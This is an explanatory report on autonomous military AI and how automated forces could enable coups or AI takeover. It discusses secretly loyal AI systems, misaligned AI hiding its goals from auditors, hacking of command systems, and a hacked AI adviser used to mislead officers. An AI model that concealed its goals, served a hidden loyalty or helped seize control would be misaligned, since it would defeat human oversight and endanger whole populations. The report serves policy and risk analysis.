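# Autonomous Military AI, Concentrated Power, and Whether Fighting Ends After a Decisive Victory

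## Automated force, victory and resistance: the terms and the questions

Autonomous military AI is software that finds targets, directs weapons and, in more advanced forms, commands armed units with little or no human action. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. An automated force consists of armed units in which AI systems, instead of people, do the fighting and perhaps the commanding. Governments want these systems because they react faster than soldiers, can cost less and keep a government's own troops out of danger. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to bring a new Autonomous Warfare Command into initial operation by October 2027.

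Rulers and coup leaders have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. If autonomous systems take over this work, one person, a small group or an AI system might dominate a country with little help from other people. How long that domination could last is a separate question, which depends largely on what happens after the victory.

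### Why rulers have needed other people

An order to clear a protest from a city square passes from the ruler through a minister, a general, a colonel and a captain to hundreds of soldiers or riot police, and carrying it out also takes drivers, clerks and jailers. Any of them can refuse, but open refusal is uncommon. More often they stall, tip off the organisers or do the job badly. Soldiers have carried out many massacres on command, so their conscience is not a reliable barrier. It helps mostly in advance, because a ruler who doubts that the troops will obey may never give the order.

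*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) argues that no single hack, mistake or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, because armies ask officers and soldiers to judge for themselves in very narrow circumstances. That is a little too strong, because nuclear weapons are an exception, as the paper goes on to discuss. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But nuclear weapons are poor tools for governing. Rulers can use them to destroy a city, but have still needed people to search houses.

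Two Soviet officers are the usual examples of what one person's judgment can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recounts how Vasili Arkhipov talked a submarine captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the captain was wrongly convinced that war had broken out. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov chose not to alert his superiors to an apparent American missile launch. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they ask for a "human in the loop". Both men were correcting an error rather than defying a ruler's deliberate order, so the two cases are better evidence about accidents than about tyranny.

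Spreading armed power among many people makes a coup harder, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers to comply, and each has a 2% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the probability that all 100 comply is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Real officers watch one another, and units tend to waver or hold together, which usually makes full compliance more likely than that. In an automated force, a hundred units that run copies of one model and receive the same order will probably all comply or all refuse. If the model also has a 2% chance of refusing, the plotters' chance of full compliance rises to nearly 98%. Developers may be able to build AI systems that can refuse orders, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats it as an open question whether military AI can leave room for the kind of disobedience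 that human officers have shown.

Some regimes have a motive to automate for this reason. An essay in War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that totalitarian governments face a threat from their own armies and that autonomous systems would reduce their dependence on soldiers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post from 2026, goes further and suggests that a state's ability to produce weapons may stop depending on its popularity. Both pieces argue from incentives, and neither gives a case of a regime that has freed itself from its soldiers. Automation could also protect a lawful government, because a colonel independent enough to refuse to fire on a crowd can also join a coup, and a force that reliably obeyed the government would be harder to turn against it. The effect of automation therefore depends largely on whom the force obeys and who can change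 that.

### Degrees of autonomy

The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

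Autonomy comes in degrees because an attack is a series of steps that engineers can automate separately. A person or machine must find a target, identify it, rank it against others, time the shot and guide the weapon in. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes this series by its military name, the "kill chain". For example, an attack drone sent to hit supply trucks on a road behind the front could fly that mission in five ways.

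| What the person does | What the software does | Status under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the drone by video link into a truck | Keeps the drone stable | Manually guided munition, outside the directive |
| Marks one truck on the screen and approves the attack | Follows that truck and steers the last two kilometres, even if jamming cuts the link | Semi-autonomous |
| Orders an attack on any military truck along ten kilometres of road, then watches and can cancel | Searches, picks a truck, times the strike | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
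| Gives the same order and has no way to cancel | Searches, picks a truck, times the strike | Autonomous |
| Tells a planning system to stop supplies reaching the front | Chooses the road, the hour and the number of drones, and sends them their orders | Autonomous weapons; no separate class for the automated commander |

The same aircraft can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether a person or the aircraft selected the truck. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, but telling it to look for a certain model of tank does not count as selecting a specific group. Jamming a weapon's radio can be enough to end human supervision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a military demand for systems that keep fighting when cut off from their operators, and adds that human control in combat may be more theoretical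 than real.

US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons outright. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no rule requires a human in the loop, though officials often cite one. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding.

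Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the directive's wording the "standard view", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and many states share in substance. They object that this definition is too broad because it covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades and even landmines, although the directive exempts mines from its own rules. A United Nations expert group has since agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, which Lundgren and Wood also find too broad.

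The definition also has a weakness when used to judge who could dominate a country. A minefield is autonomous on the standard view but doesn't give its owner an army. A few loyal operators marking targets for several hundred semi-autonomous drones, however, might replace an infantry battalion, including everyone in it who could have refused. None of those drones would be autonomous in the directive's sense. It is more useful to count the people whose refusal could still stop an operation.

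That count falls fastest when AI takes on command roles. A command node is any person or system that receives orders, breaks them into smaller ones and passes them on. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum and describes how Western armies already delegate. Under "mission command", a leader states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. An AI system that replaces a subordinate officer takes over the officer's discretion as well as the work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system, and that the official definition should include it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive updated within 90 days, but in November Lundgren and Wood were still using the 2023 text.

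### Three ways to dominate

A president, a defence minister or the general in charge of the drone units may already have authority over an automated force, and so has no need to hack into it. Their orders are genuine, and the machines carry them out without a human officer in between who would have refused.

An outsider has to take control of the force before using it, for example by hacking the command system or tampering with the software before delivery. The outsider could be a foreign state, a criminal group or someone at the company that supplies the system. This control may not last, because the owners will try to cut the outsider's links to the machines or destroy them once they notice. The outsider therefore has to win quickly or stay hidden.

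The remaining possibility is that no human is in charge. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and scores rather than writing their behaviour rule by rule, and training can instil goals they did not intend. For example, a system scored on war games might learn to exploit the scoring. Misalignment alone may cause only a malfunction. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power, acting on their own goals rather than a human's orders. This requires capability as well as misalignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the danger as AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it, and lists human takeover, by whoever controls the most capable AI, as a separate risk.

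Humans can lose control of military AI without the AI revolting. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments gradually hand their drone fleets to AI systems, because the systems manage large fleets better than people do. Leaders also program their red lines into the drones to look tough. When they later want to reverse course, doing so is difficult in practice and embarrassing in front of voters. The AI systems may have no aims of their own, which makes this a borderline case of AI takeover, but the humans have still lost the use of their army.

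These situations could look identical to people on the street, but they differ in what the victor needs from the defeated. A ruler normally wants a working country, with tax revenue and open ports, while a foreign intruder may only want to cripple it. What a misaligned AI would need from a population depends on its goals and on whether machines can do the work people now do.

### Winning, holding and ending resistance

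The Pentagon team building the Autonomous Warfare Command is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows beat a larger French army. But France won the war around 1453, as Vincent observes. A new weapon can win a battle without deciding the war, and even a decisive victory, meaning the destruction of the enemy's ability to win by organised war, leaves much unsettled.

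Imagine an island republic of two million people with an army of 9,000. A general on the mainland sends 20,000 attack drones. In four days the drones destroy the army's vehicles, radars and headquarters, and the government surrenders. The general has won, and nobody on the island can raise a force that would reverse the result.

The general starts holding the island on the fifth day. He wants the port to work and the taxes to come in. His drones can burn any truck, but nearly all the trucks carry flour, and burning those would close the port. He has to find the one carrying explosives. The identification problem is the difficulty of telling resisters from the rest of the population. Patrols, cameras, informers and a cooperative local administration all help. Suppose that after a year he has enough of them that the trucks run, the courts sit, and he controls every town.

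Resistance has not ended. Some 300 people in the hills cut the power line to the port every few weeks, and the dockers work slowly on purpose. Such remnant resistance, which includes fighting, sabotage or refusal by the defeated after a decisive victory, cannot dislodge the general, but it might go on for decades. It stops if he catches everyone involved, if they lose heart, or if the two sides come to terms. The saboteurs can bargain with their residual capacity, which is the harm or delay that a beaten side can still inflict. The general has reason to make a concession or two to end it, but the saboteurs know he can take the concessions back once they hand over their explosives. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it.

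Resistance can also end without anyone holding the island. The general could go home, or he could kill all two million people and would not need to tell resisters from anyone else. If he wants dockers for his port, he has a practical reason to spare the islanders, apart from any moral one, but a victor with no use for them lacks that practical reason.

### The order of the questions

Judging the risk requires answering five questions in order, because most of them arise only if the previous question has a particular answer.

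1. Who can take control of the force? The candidates are the people with lawful authority over it, outsiders who could capture it, and the AI systems that run it.
2. Is enough of the force automated? A hijacked drone squadron achieves little if the rest of the army consists of people who will fight back. "Enough" may be well short of "most", however, since Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.
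3. What does holding the population need, in soldiers, machines and information, and can the victor supply it?
4. Could the victor and the defeated settle? This depends on what each side can still offer or threaten, and on whether either can believe the other.
5. Would the victor stop fighting once it had nothing left to fear? For a human ruler there is a long historical record to consult. For a dominant AI there is none, and the answer has to come from reasoning about its goals and about what survivors could still do to it.

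The first three form a chain of probabilities. The chance of lasting domination is the chance that someone takes control, times the chance that the force is then large enough to win, times the chance that the winner can then hold what it has won. With invented values of 10%, 30% and 50%, that comes to 1.5%. If any one factor is small, the product is small. But each factor after the first depends on the earlier ones having happened. People will mostly try to seize an automated force when there is a large one to seize, so the second factor should be higher than an estimate based on today's armies. Anyone who estimates the three separately and multiplies them will therefore probably get too low a result.

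The fourth and fifth questions are not factors in that product, because domination can last with or without a settlement. But their answers determine how long the killing goes on and which of the people living under domination survive.

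## Counting who could take control of an automated force

The more human command nodes an order passes through, the more people could refuse it. In an example from Torges, an order to take and hold an island becomes, several ranks down, a course for one ship and a target for one gun crew. If every soldier followed their own judgment, the army would work at cross-purposes, so soldiers have a general duty to obey. But they can still question or refuse some orders, so a corrupt headquarters cannot rely on everyone beneath it.

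### How automation lowers the count

Automation is starting at the bottom of the chain of command. Under the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which replace human wingmen who could have hesitated. The next step is a lead machine, such as a large drone that carries smaller ones. A commander tells it to suppress the air defences in a sector, and it works out the separate flights and attacks itself. A guest of Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast expects drone swarms to change command and control more than the aircraft themselves. Torges sees no reason in principle to stop at one layer. Higher machines could direct the lead machines, until a single person sits above a network that carries out that person's wishes.

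Take an invented air wing of 60 aircraft, and suppose that a plotter needs 40 of them.

| How the wing works | People directing aircraft | Aircraft per person | People who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot in every aircraft | 60 | 1 | 40 |
| Each pilot leads four drones | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Officers set goals for lead machines | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| One commander sets goals for the whole wing | 1 | 60 | 1 |

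The last column matters most in Torges's account because the risk depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. Most of the fall, from 40 people to 8, happens at the first step, when a human pilot still leads every formation. A government could therefore keep people "in the loop" throughout and still lose most of the people whose refusal would have stopped a coup.

The count means something slightly different for each kind of attacker. A general planning a coup has to win over people. A hacker has to break into nodes, which can be human or machine. A misaligned AI that already runs one of the higher nodes doesn't need to break in or to persuade the people it has replaced.

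Torges assumes that the machines obey perfectly. Machines that could recognise an unlawful order and refuse it would restore some of the protection. *Losing the Loop*, an article from INSS, the US National Defense University's strategic studies institute, raises a different objection. It argues that greater autonomy moves human authority to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation, and spreads it across designers, commanders and operators. But a programmer who can alter every drone in the fleet is one more person who might seize it, and may have no means of stopping anyone else from doing so. Automation can therefore leave more people able to take control and fewer able to prevent it.

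This concentration could happen without anyone wanting it. Torges expects it as a by-product of armies seeking more capability at lower cost, and thinks a rival's automation may leave a government little choice but to automate too. Whether armies will automate that far is a separate question.

### Four routes to control

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups takes the plotter's point of view. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers completely. Such AI would create three conditions that make a coup easier. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system is openly designed to obey one person or small group above law and institutions. The second is secret loyalty, where the system covertly obeys someone other than its apparent commander. The third is exclusive access, where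 a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else has. The report derives four ways to stage a coup with military AI from these conditions.

A head of state or senior military official could take control through a command structure loyal to one person, but only once the armed forces widely use autonomous weapons. Forethought imagines a government rushing to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival grows. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear rule for when the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, said in an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that current US law might well allow military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief.

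This kind of loyalty is the easiest to discover, because somebody has to write it into the system's specification. Testers can also give the machines unlawful orders in simulation. But a weapon's specification may be secret, and a popular president may get the system adopted even if everybody knows about the loyalty. A good specification is also hard to write, because a court and a president may disagree in a constitutional crisis about which orders are legal, and the machine would have to follow one or the other. Forethought adds that a leader with AI assistance could build a legal justification that gets the machines to comply, so good results in ordinary tests would be limited evidence that they would refuse unlawful orders in a real crisis.

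An executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to give military AI a **secret loyalty**, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also manage it. The plotter needs the armed forces to have already deployed the corrupted AI, but the corruption could happen years earlier. Once a company's internal systems have a secret loyalty, they could pass it on to the systems they help to build, and eventually to military ones. Security checks made when the armed forces buy a system might come too late.

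Insiders or auditors could expose the plot. The work would currently take many skilled people, and some of them would probably notice and talk. Auditors can examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Both protections weaken if AI systems take over the development work and the auditors have weaker AI than the company they are auditing. Forethought concedes that detection methods will improve too, so the plotter may not keep the advantage. Researchers had already trained models to hide their goals by April 2025, but Forethought's report that month still described such deception as basic and easy to discover.

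A misaligned AI that conceals its goals might look to an auditor much like an AI that is secretly loyal to a person, though no human is waiting to give it orders. A plotter could also mistake one for the other, and stage a coup with systems that only seem loyal. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed until the AI systems took power for themselves.

**Hacking** is a route open to anyone with a large lead in offensive cyber capability, inside or outside the country. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the president uses restricted cyber tools against his own army after the legislature opposes him. Autonomous weapons must be in wide use, but seizing some and disabling others could be enough. If one company's AI designed most of them and reused the same software, a few flaws could expose the majority. Breaking into many different systems at once would be implausible if their designers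 had worked separately.

Close monitoring of the strongest cyber tools might reveal preparations for an attack. Otherwise the owners may learn of it only when their machines stop responding, which leaves them little time to react. A single company has already decided who could use an AI model with strong hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of that ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. The purpose was defensive, and attacking ordinary software is very different from commanding a fleet of weapons.

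**A secret build-up** could happen even if the state's own army has automated nothing. The plotter needs exclusive access to AI that can design weapons, and factories that can make them with few or no workers. A head of state might abuse procurement rules to assemble a personal guard. An AI company's chief executive might build a huge industry of general-purpose robots, then switch it to weapons when the government tries to break up the company. Private armies have always been slow to build and hard to hide because they take so many people. Automation would leave fewer potential whistleblowers, but the factory sites, electricity demand and deliveries of parts would still be visible. Forethought recommends judging a factory by what it could produce rather than by what its owner says it is for.

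A chief executive's private army looks like the hardest of these projects, because it requires an industrial base as well as a technological lead. Making the machines openly loyal to a leader requires the least. The leader needs only the weapons and a decision about whom they obey, not a lead over rival AI developers or a hidden flaw in the machines.

One route can also lead to another. In Forethought's fictional example, set in 2030, the head of a centralised government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him, and the Pentagon deploys the results. He has used AI systems that were openly loyal to him within the project to put secretly loyal ones in the military. A government that checked only its army's command rules would miss this, because the secret loyalty was built into the systems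 in the laboratory.

### What the record of coups covers

Coups by automated forces are all hypothetical, so the evidence that a small force can seize power comes from ordinary coups. Forethought cites over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. In one of Forethought's examples, 150 soldiers overthrew a president.

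The total comes from a dataset by the political scientists Powell and Thyne. Their 2011 paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and open effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet attempt of 1991, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. Coups have become less common since the 1960s but have not stopped, and Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026.

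The success rate of coup plots depends partly on whether conspiracies count as attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the cases in which they acted, but in only 41% if conspiracies are included. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because governments and journalists never hear of many abandoned plots.

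These success rates are a poor guide to the odds of an automated coup. Powell and Thyne counted generals and ministers who turned against their president, but left out 52 cases in which leaders seized extra power for themselves, as well as attacks by foreign governments and mercenaries. Their data would therefore exclude a president who used loyal drones to close parliament, or a coup by an AI company's chief executive or a foreign hacker.

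The attempts also come mostly from places unlike the countries that lead in AI. Africa had 169 and the Americas 145, while Europe had 12, of which four succeeded. Most officers in established democracies never try, because they expect to fail. Automation could change that expectation, so it might affect the number of attempts there more than the success rate.

### What dividing command does

Both Torges and Forethought propose, among other remedies, limiting how much of the force any one person or system can control. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows when this helps. Suppose a force has ten equal units, each with a probability of 0.2 of complying with a plotter. They decide independently, and the coup needs at least six. The chance of getting six or more is

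Σ C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k), summed from k = 6 to k = 10,

which comes to 0.6%. Now let one controller command all ten units and have the same 0.2 probability of complying. The chance is 20%, about thirty times higher. With two controllers of five units each, the plotter needs both, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

The result changes sharply if the plotter needs only five units. With ten separately controlled units, the plotter has a 3.3% chance. With two controllers, either one is enough, so the chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, which is worse than the 20% chance with a single controller. The table extends the example to smaller coups and to a force with five controllers.

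| Units the coup needs | One controller of ten | Two controllers of five | Five controllers of two | Ten separate units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 36% | 26% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

Dividing command helps only if no single part can carry out a coup alone, and sometimes not even then. If a coup needs three of ten separately controlled units, the plotter still has a 32% chance of success, because two units will comply on average and the plotter needs only one more. Dividing command further can also increase the risk. If the coup needs six units, five controllers are slightly riskier than two, because the plotter needs three of the five rather than both of the two.

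Historical coups that needed only a few battalions belong in the lower half of the table, where splitting an automated force into independent commands could make a coup more likely by giving plotters more people to approach.

The example holds the probability of compliance at 0.2 throughout, which is convenient but unrealistic. A government would presumably vet the sole controller of its whole army more carefully than it vets ten brigade commanders, but the sole controller also has more to gain. For a hacker, the 0.2 would be the chance of breaking into one command system, and a defender with only one system to protect can spend more on it.

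### Whether the units really decide separately

Human officers do not decide independently whether to back a coup. In *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others are likely to choose. According to a review in Lawfare, he also considers theories that coups resemble battles, which the stronger side should win, or elections, which the side preferred by more officers should win. If a coup is a coordination game, a weaker and less popular side can still win as long as everyone expects it to.

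Officers generally want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses that people on the ground struggle to tell whether a coup is working, and that guessing wrong is dangerous. Plotters exploit this by seizing the radio station and announcing that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement starts to look true. Davidson described another tactic to AXRP, in which the plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Each commander who stays silent makes it harder for the next one to object. A tenth of the army can prevail this way even if most of the rest would prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that about one another.

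Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to appear in control. Some of the causation may run the other way, since plotters with real support can more easily look certain to win. But the theory explains how very small forces have won, which is hard to explain by firepower alone.

Suppose the plotter in the ten-unit example makes a broadcast, and there is a 20% chance that the officers believe it. If they do, each unit has a 90% chance of joining, and if they don't, a 2.5% chance. Each unit still joins 20% of the time overall, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2. But the chance of getting at least six units rises from 0.6% to about 20%, the same as with one controller, so ten human commanders who watch one another may offer hardly more protection than one.

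This weakens the contrast between human and automated armies, though less in established democracies than in countries where coups are common. Where coups are common, officers expect their colleagues to join one, so automation may remove little protection. In an established democracy, officers expect their colleagues to stay loyal, which makes loyalty the safe choice. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in these democracies to this shared expectation and to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions. Established democracies would therefore lose the most protection if machines replaced their officers.

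Machines' decisions may not depend on guesses about who will win, but they can be linked through their software. Ten drone brigades with ten commanders might all run one developer's model. Buying from several suppliers may not remove the link, since Forethought warns that the suppliers might all have used the same company's AI to design their systems. If the ten-unit example includes a 5% chance that somebody has corrupted this common source and gained all ten units, the plotter's chance rises from 0.6% to about 5.6%, and no further division of command can bring it below 5%. A useful count therefore has to include independent software sources as well as commanders.

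The behavior of the uncorrupted machines matters just as much. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of the AI systems to be secretly loyal, if the other 90% default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. That would put an automated force in the bottom row of the table, where one unit is enough. Even with a much smaller chance of corruption, say 1% for each supplier, ten independent suppliers would give a plotter almost a 10% chance of corrupting at least one, compared with 1% for a single supplier. Diversity protects the government only if the uncorrupted machines, or human troops, would resist the corrupted ones. But machines that can decide for themselves when to fight other parts of the army could start a civil war by mistake.

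AI could also make human officers' decisions less independent of one another. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on the same models lose the variety of judgment that would let some of them notice what the models miss. In a scenario described by Forethought, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The adviser serves the same purpose as the captured radio station, but it can also answer each officer's doubts in private. An army could be vulnerable to this kind of coup even if it kept a human officer at every node.

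## Checking whether enough of the force is automated

Whoever captures an automated force gets only the part of the army that runs without people. Public evidence suggests that this part was still small everywhere in December 2026. Software steers many weapons through the last seconds of flight and suggests many of the targets, but people launch nearly all the weapons and give the orders. Some AI researchers expect armies to become wholly dependent on AI, while some former soldiers think this is decades away or may never happen.

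### What weapons do without people

Software can guide a weapon in flight, select its target, advise people on plans, or command units. Armies have automated guidance the most and command hardly at all.

Some of this automation is old. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a missile that a pilot fires at an enemy radar. After some distance, the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after launch. Warships carry a rapid-fire gun called the Phalanx, whose operator can let an algorithm choose among incoming missiles when there are too many for a person to handle. Both weapons do narrow jobs and would be of little use for holding a capital city.

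Drones would be more useful, and parts of their work have been automated in the war in Ukraine. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reports that both armies field drones that sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack on their own. Until the summer of 2026, neither side had used machine vision on a large scale for anything beyond this last stage.

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that made the case public. About six Molniya drones were flying together, and none was transmitting a radio signal. They had cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have steered them. Inside, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The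 one they examined from the strike held images of the terrain for navigation, and its code showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise. An operator had apparently sent the drones to the petrol station and left the software to choose what to hit there. The Insider adds that the software was looking for propane tanks, but that the drone failed to get around a building and blew up nearby.

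Under the US definition this was an autonomous weapon, and nobody could have cancelled the attack. According to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The officials and specialists who examined the wreckage were working for or alongside Ukraine, and have a wartime interest in the story. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed people. Still, a drone with a camera and no antenna is hard to explain unless it flew without a pilot, so that finding seems fairly secure. It is less certain how much freedom the software had. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes the drones as completely beyond their operators' control, which is true of the flight, but people had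 already picked the area, loaded the software and launched the drones.

Once a drone without a radio is in the air, hackers cannot take it over and its owner cannot call it back. Whoever loads the software and launches the drone controls it, so an outsider would have to tamper with it beforehand. A small computer that recognises propane tanks cannot plan a campaign. Thousands of these drones would give a plotter firepower, but the plotter would still need people or a much more capable AI to direct them.

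More of these weapons are coming. Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets. But *Russia Shifts Drone Tactics to Low-Altitude, Manually Controlled Strikes* (Dubovyk, July 2026) reported that Russian forces were increasingly using human pilots to fly drones as low as 22 metres, under Ukrainian radar and past interceptors. Where the radio link works, a skilled pilot may still be the better choice. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at CNAS, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that most drones were remotely controlled. He expects competition to push humans out of many decisions, but over decades.

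The public evidence about China is mostly about intelligence work. Recorded Future (2025), a security research company, found Chinese military patent applications for using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports. One state-owned institute proposed training a military language model on every major kind of intelligence, from intercepted signals to human informants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Chinese firm that claimed to have tracked more than 100 US warships by comparing large amounts of ship and flight data. US officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications but still worried about the firms' rise. Patents describe designs that an army may never use, and the firm was advertising itself. Neither source helps much in estimating how many Chinese weapons can choose their own targets.

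### More capable AI in the headquarters

The AI that can write reports and compare plans is used mainly in offices and headquarters. The Pentagon's main system of this kind, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence and recommends targets. In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times reports that software generated hundreds of the strike coordinates, while Moffett says Maven helped generate over 1,000 targets a day. By either account, software did a large share of the work that targeting staff used to do by hand.

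If one person spent half an hour checking each target, checking a thousand targets a day would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military could easily provide that many people, so speed alone does not force it to give up human checks. But a commander who wants more targets has to add checkers, shorten the checks or drop them.

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the school was still marked as part of a neighbouring military compound, though the two had been separated years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data. Sources who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school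 strike* blamed people, not the AI. The strike is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the AI, but it does show that a target can pass through an army full of human officers without anyone stopping it. Keating cites similar reports from Gaza, where Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

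A false report about a Chinese ship came closer to starting a new conflict. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report warned that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military "swung into action", according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), citing CNN, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and military planes were in the air before officials discovered the mistake and called off a planned boarding. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately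 comment.

No autonomous weapons were involved, and humans held every position in the chain of command. One wrong answer still passed far along that chain because each officer acted sensibly on a report that looked real. Officials eventually caught it, but Keating points out that nobody has explained how. If they caught it through a routine check, the system worked, though late. If someone noticed by chance, a more careful forgery might have led American sailors to board the ship. Boarding a ship is still far less serious than a coup, and the planes turned back on an ordinary order from a human.

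People may pass such errors on because they defer to the AI. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, a business school, found people relying on a chatbot's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Officers may behave differently because they are trained and face more serious consequences, but they also have less time. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, and that AI makes it easier for them to be confident without knowing where the data came from.

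Even Maven only makes recommendations, and no army is publicly known to let an AI system issue orders to large units on its own authority. The US programme in which one aircraft directs several drones keeps a pilot in charge. So capable AI is used in headquarters, where it doesn't control weapons, while most armed machines run much simpler software. An AI takeover using existing weapons would require armies to connect capable AI to those machines, or people to carry out an AI's orders because they thought the orders came from humans.

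### Who sets the limits on use

Private companies make the most capable models, so they have some say in what armies do with them. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested this influence by refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted access for "any lawful purpose". *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to its rival OpenAI. The Pentagon also named Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in two federal courts on March 9. A San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the ban on Claude, according to the blog post *Hallucinating the Firing Solution* (2026), and the dispute also reached an appeals court in Washington.

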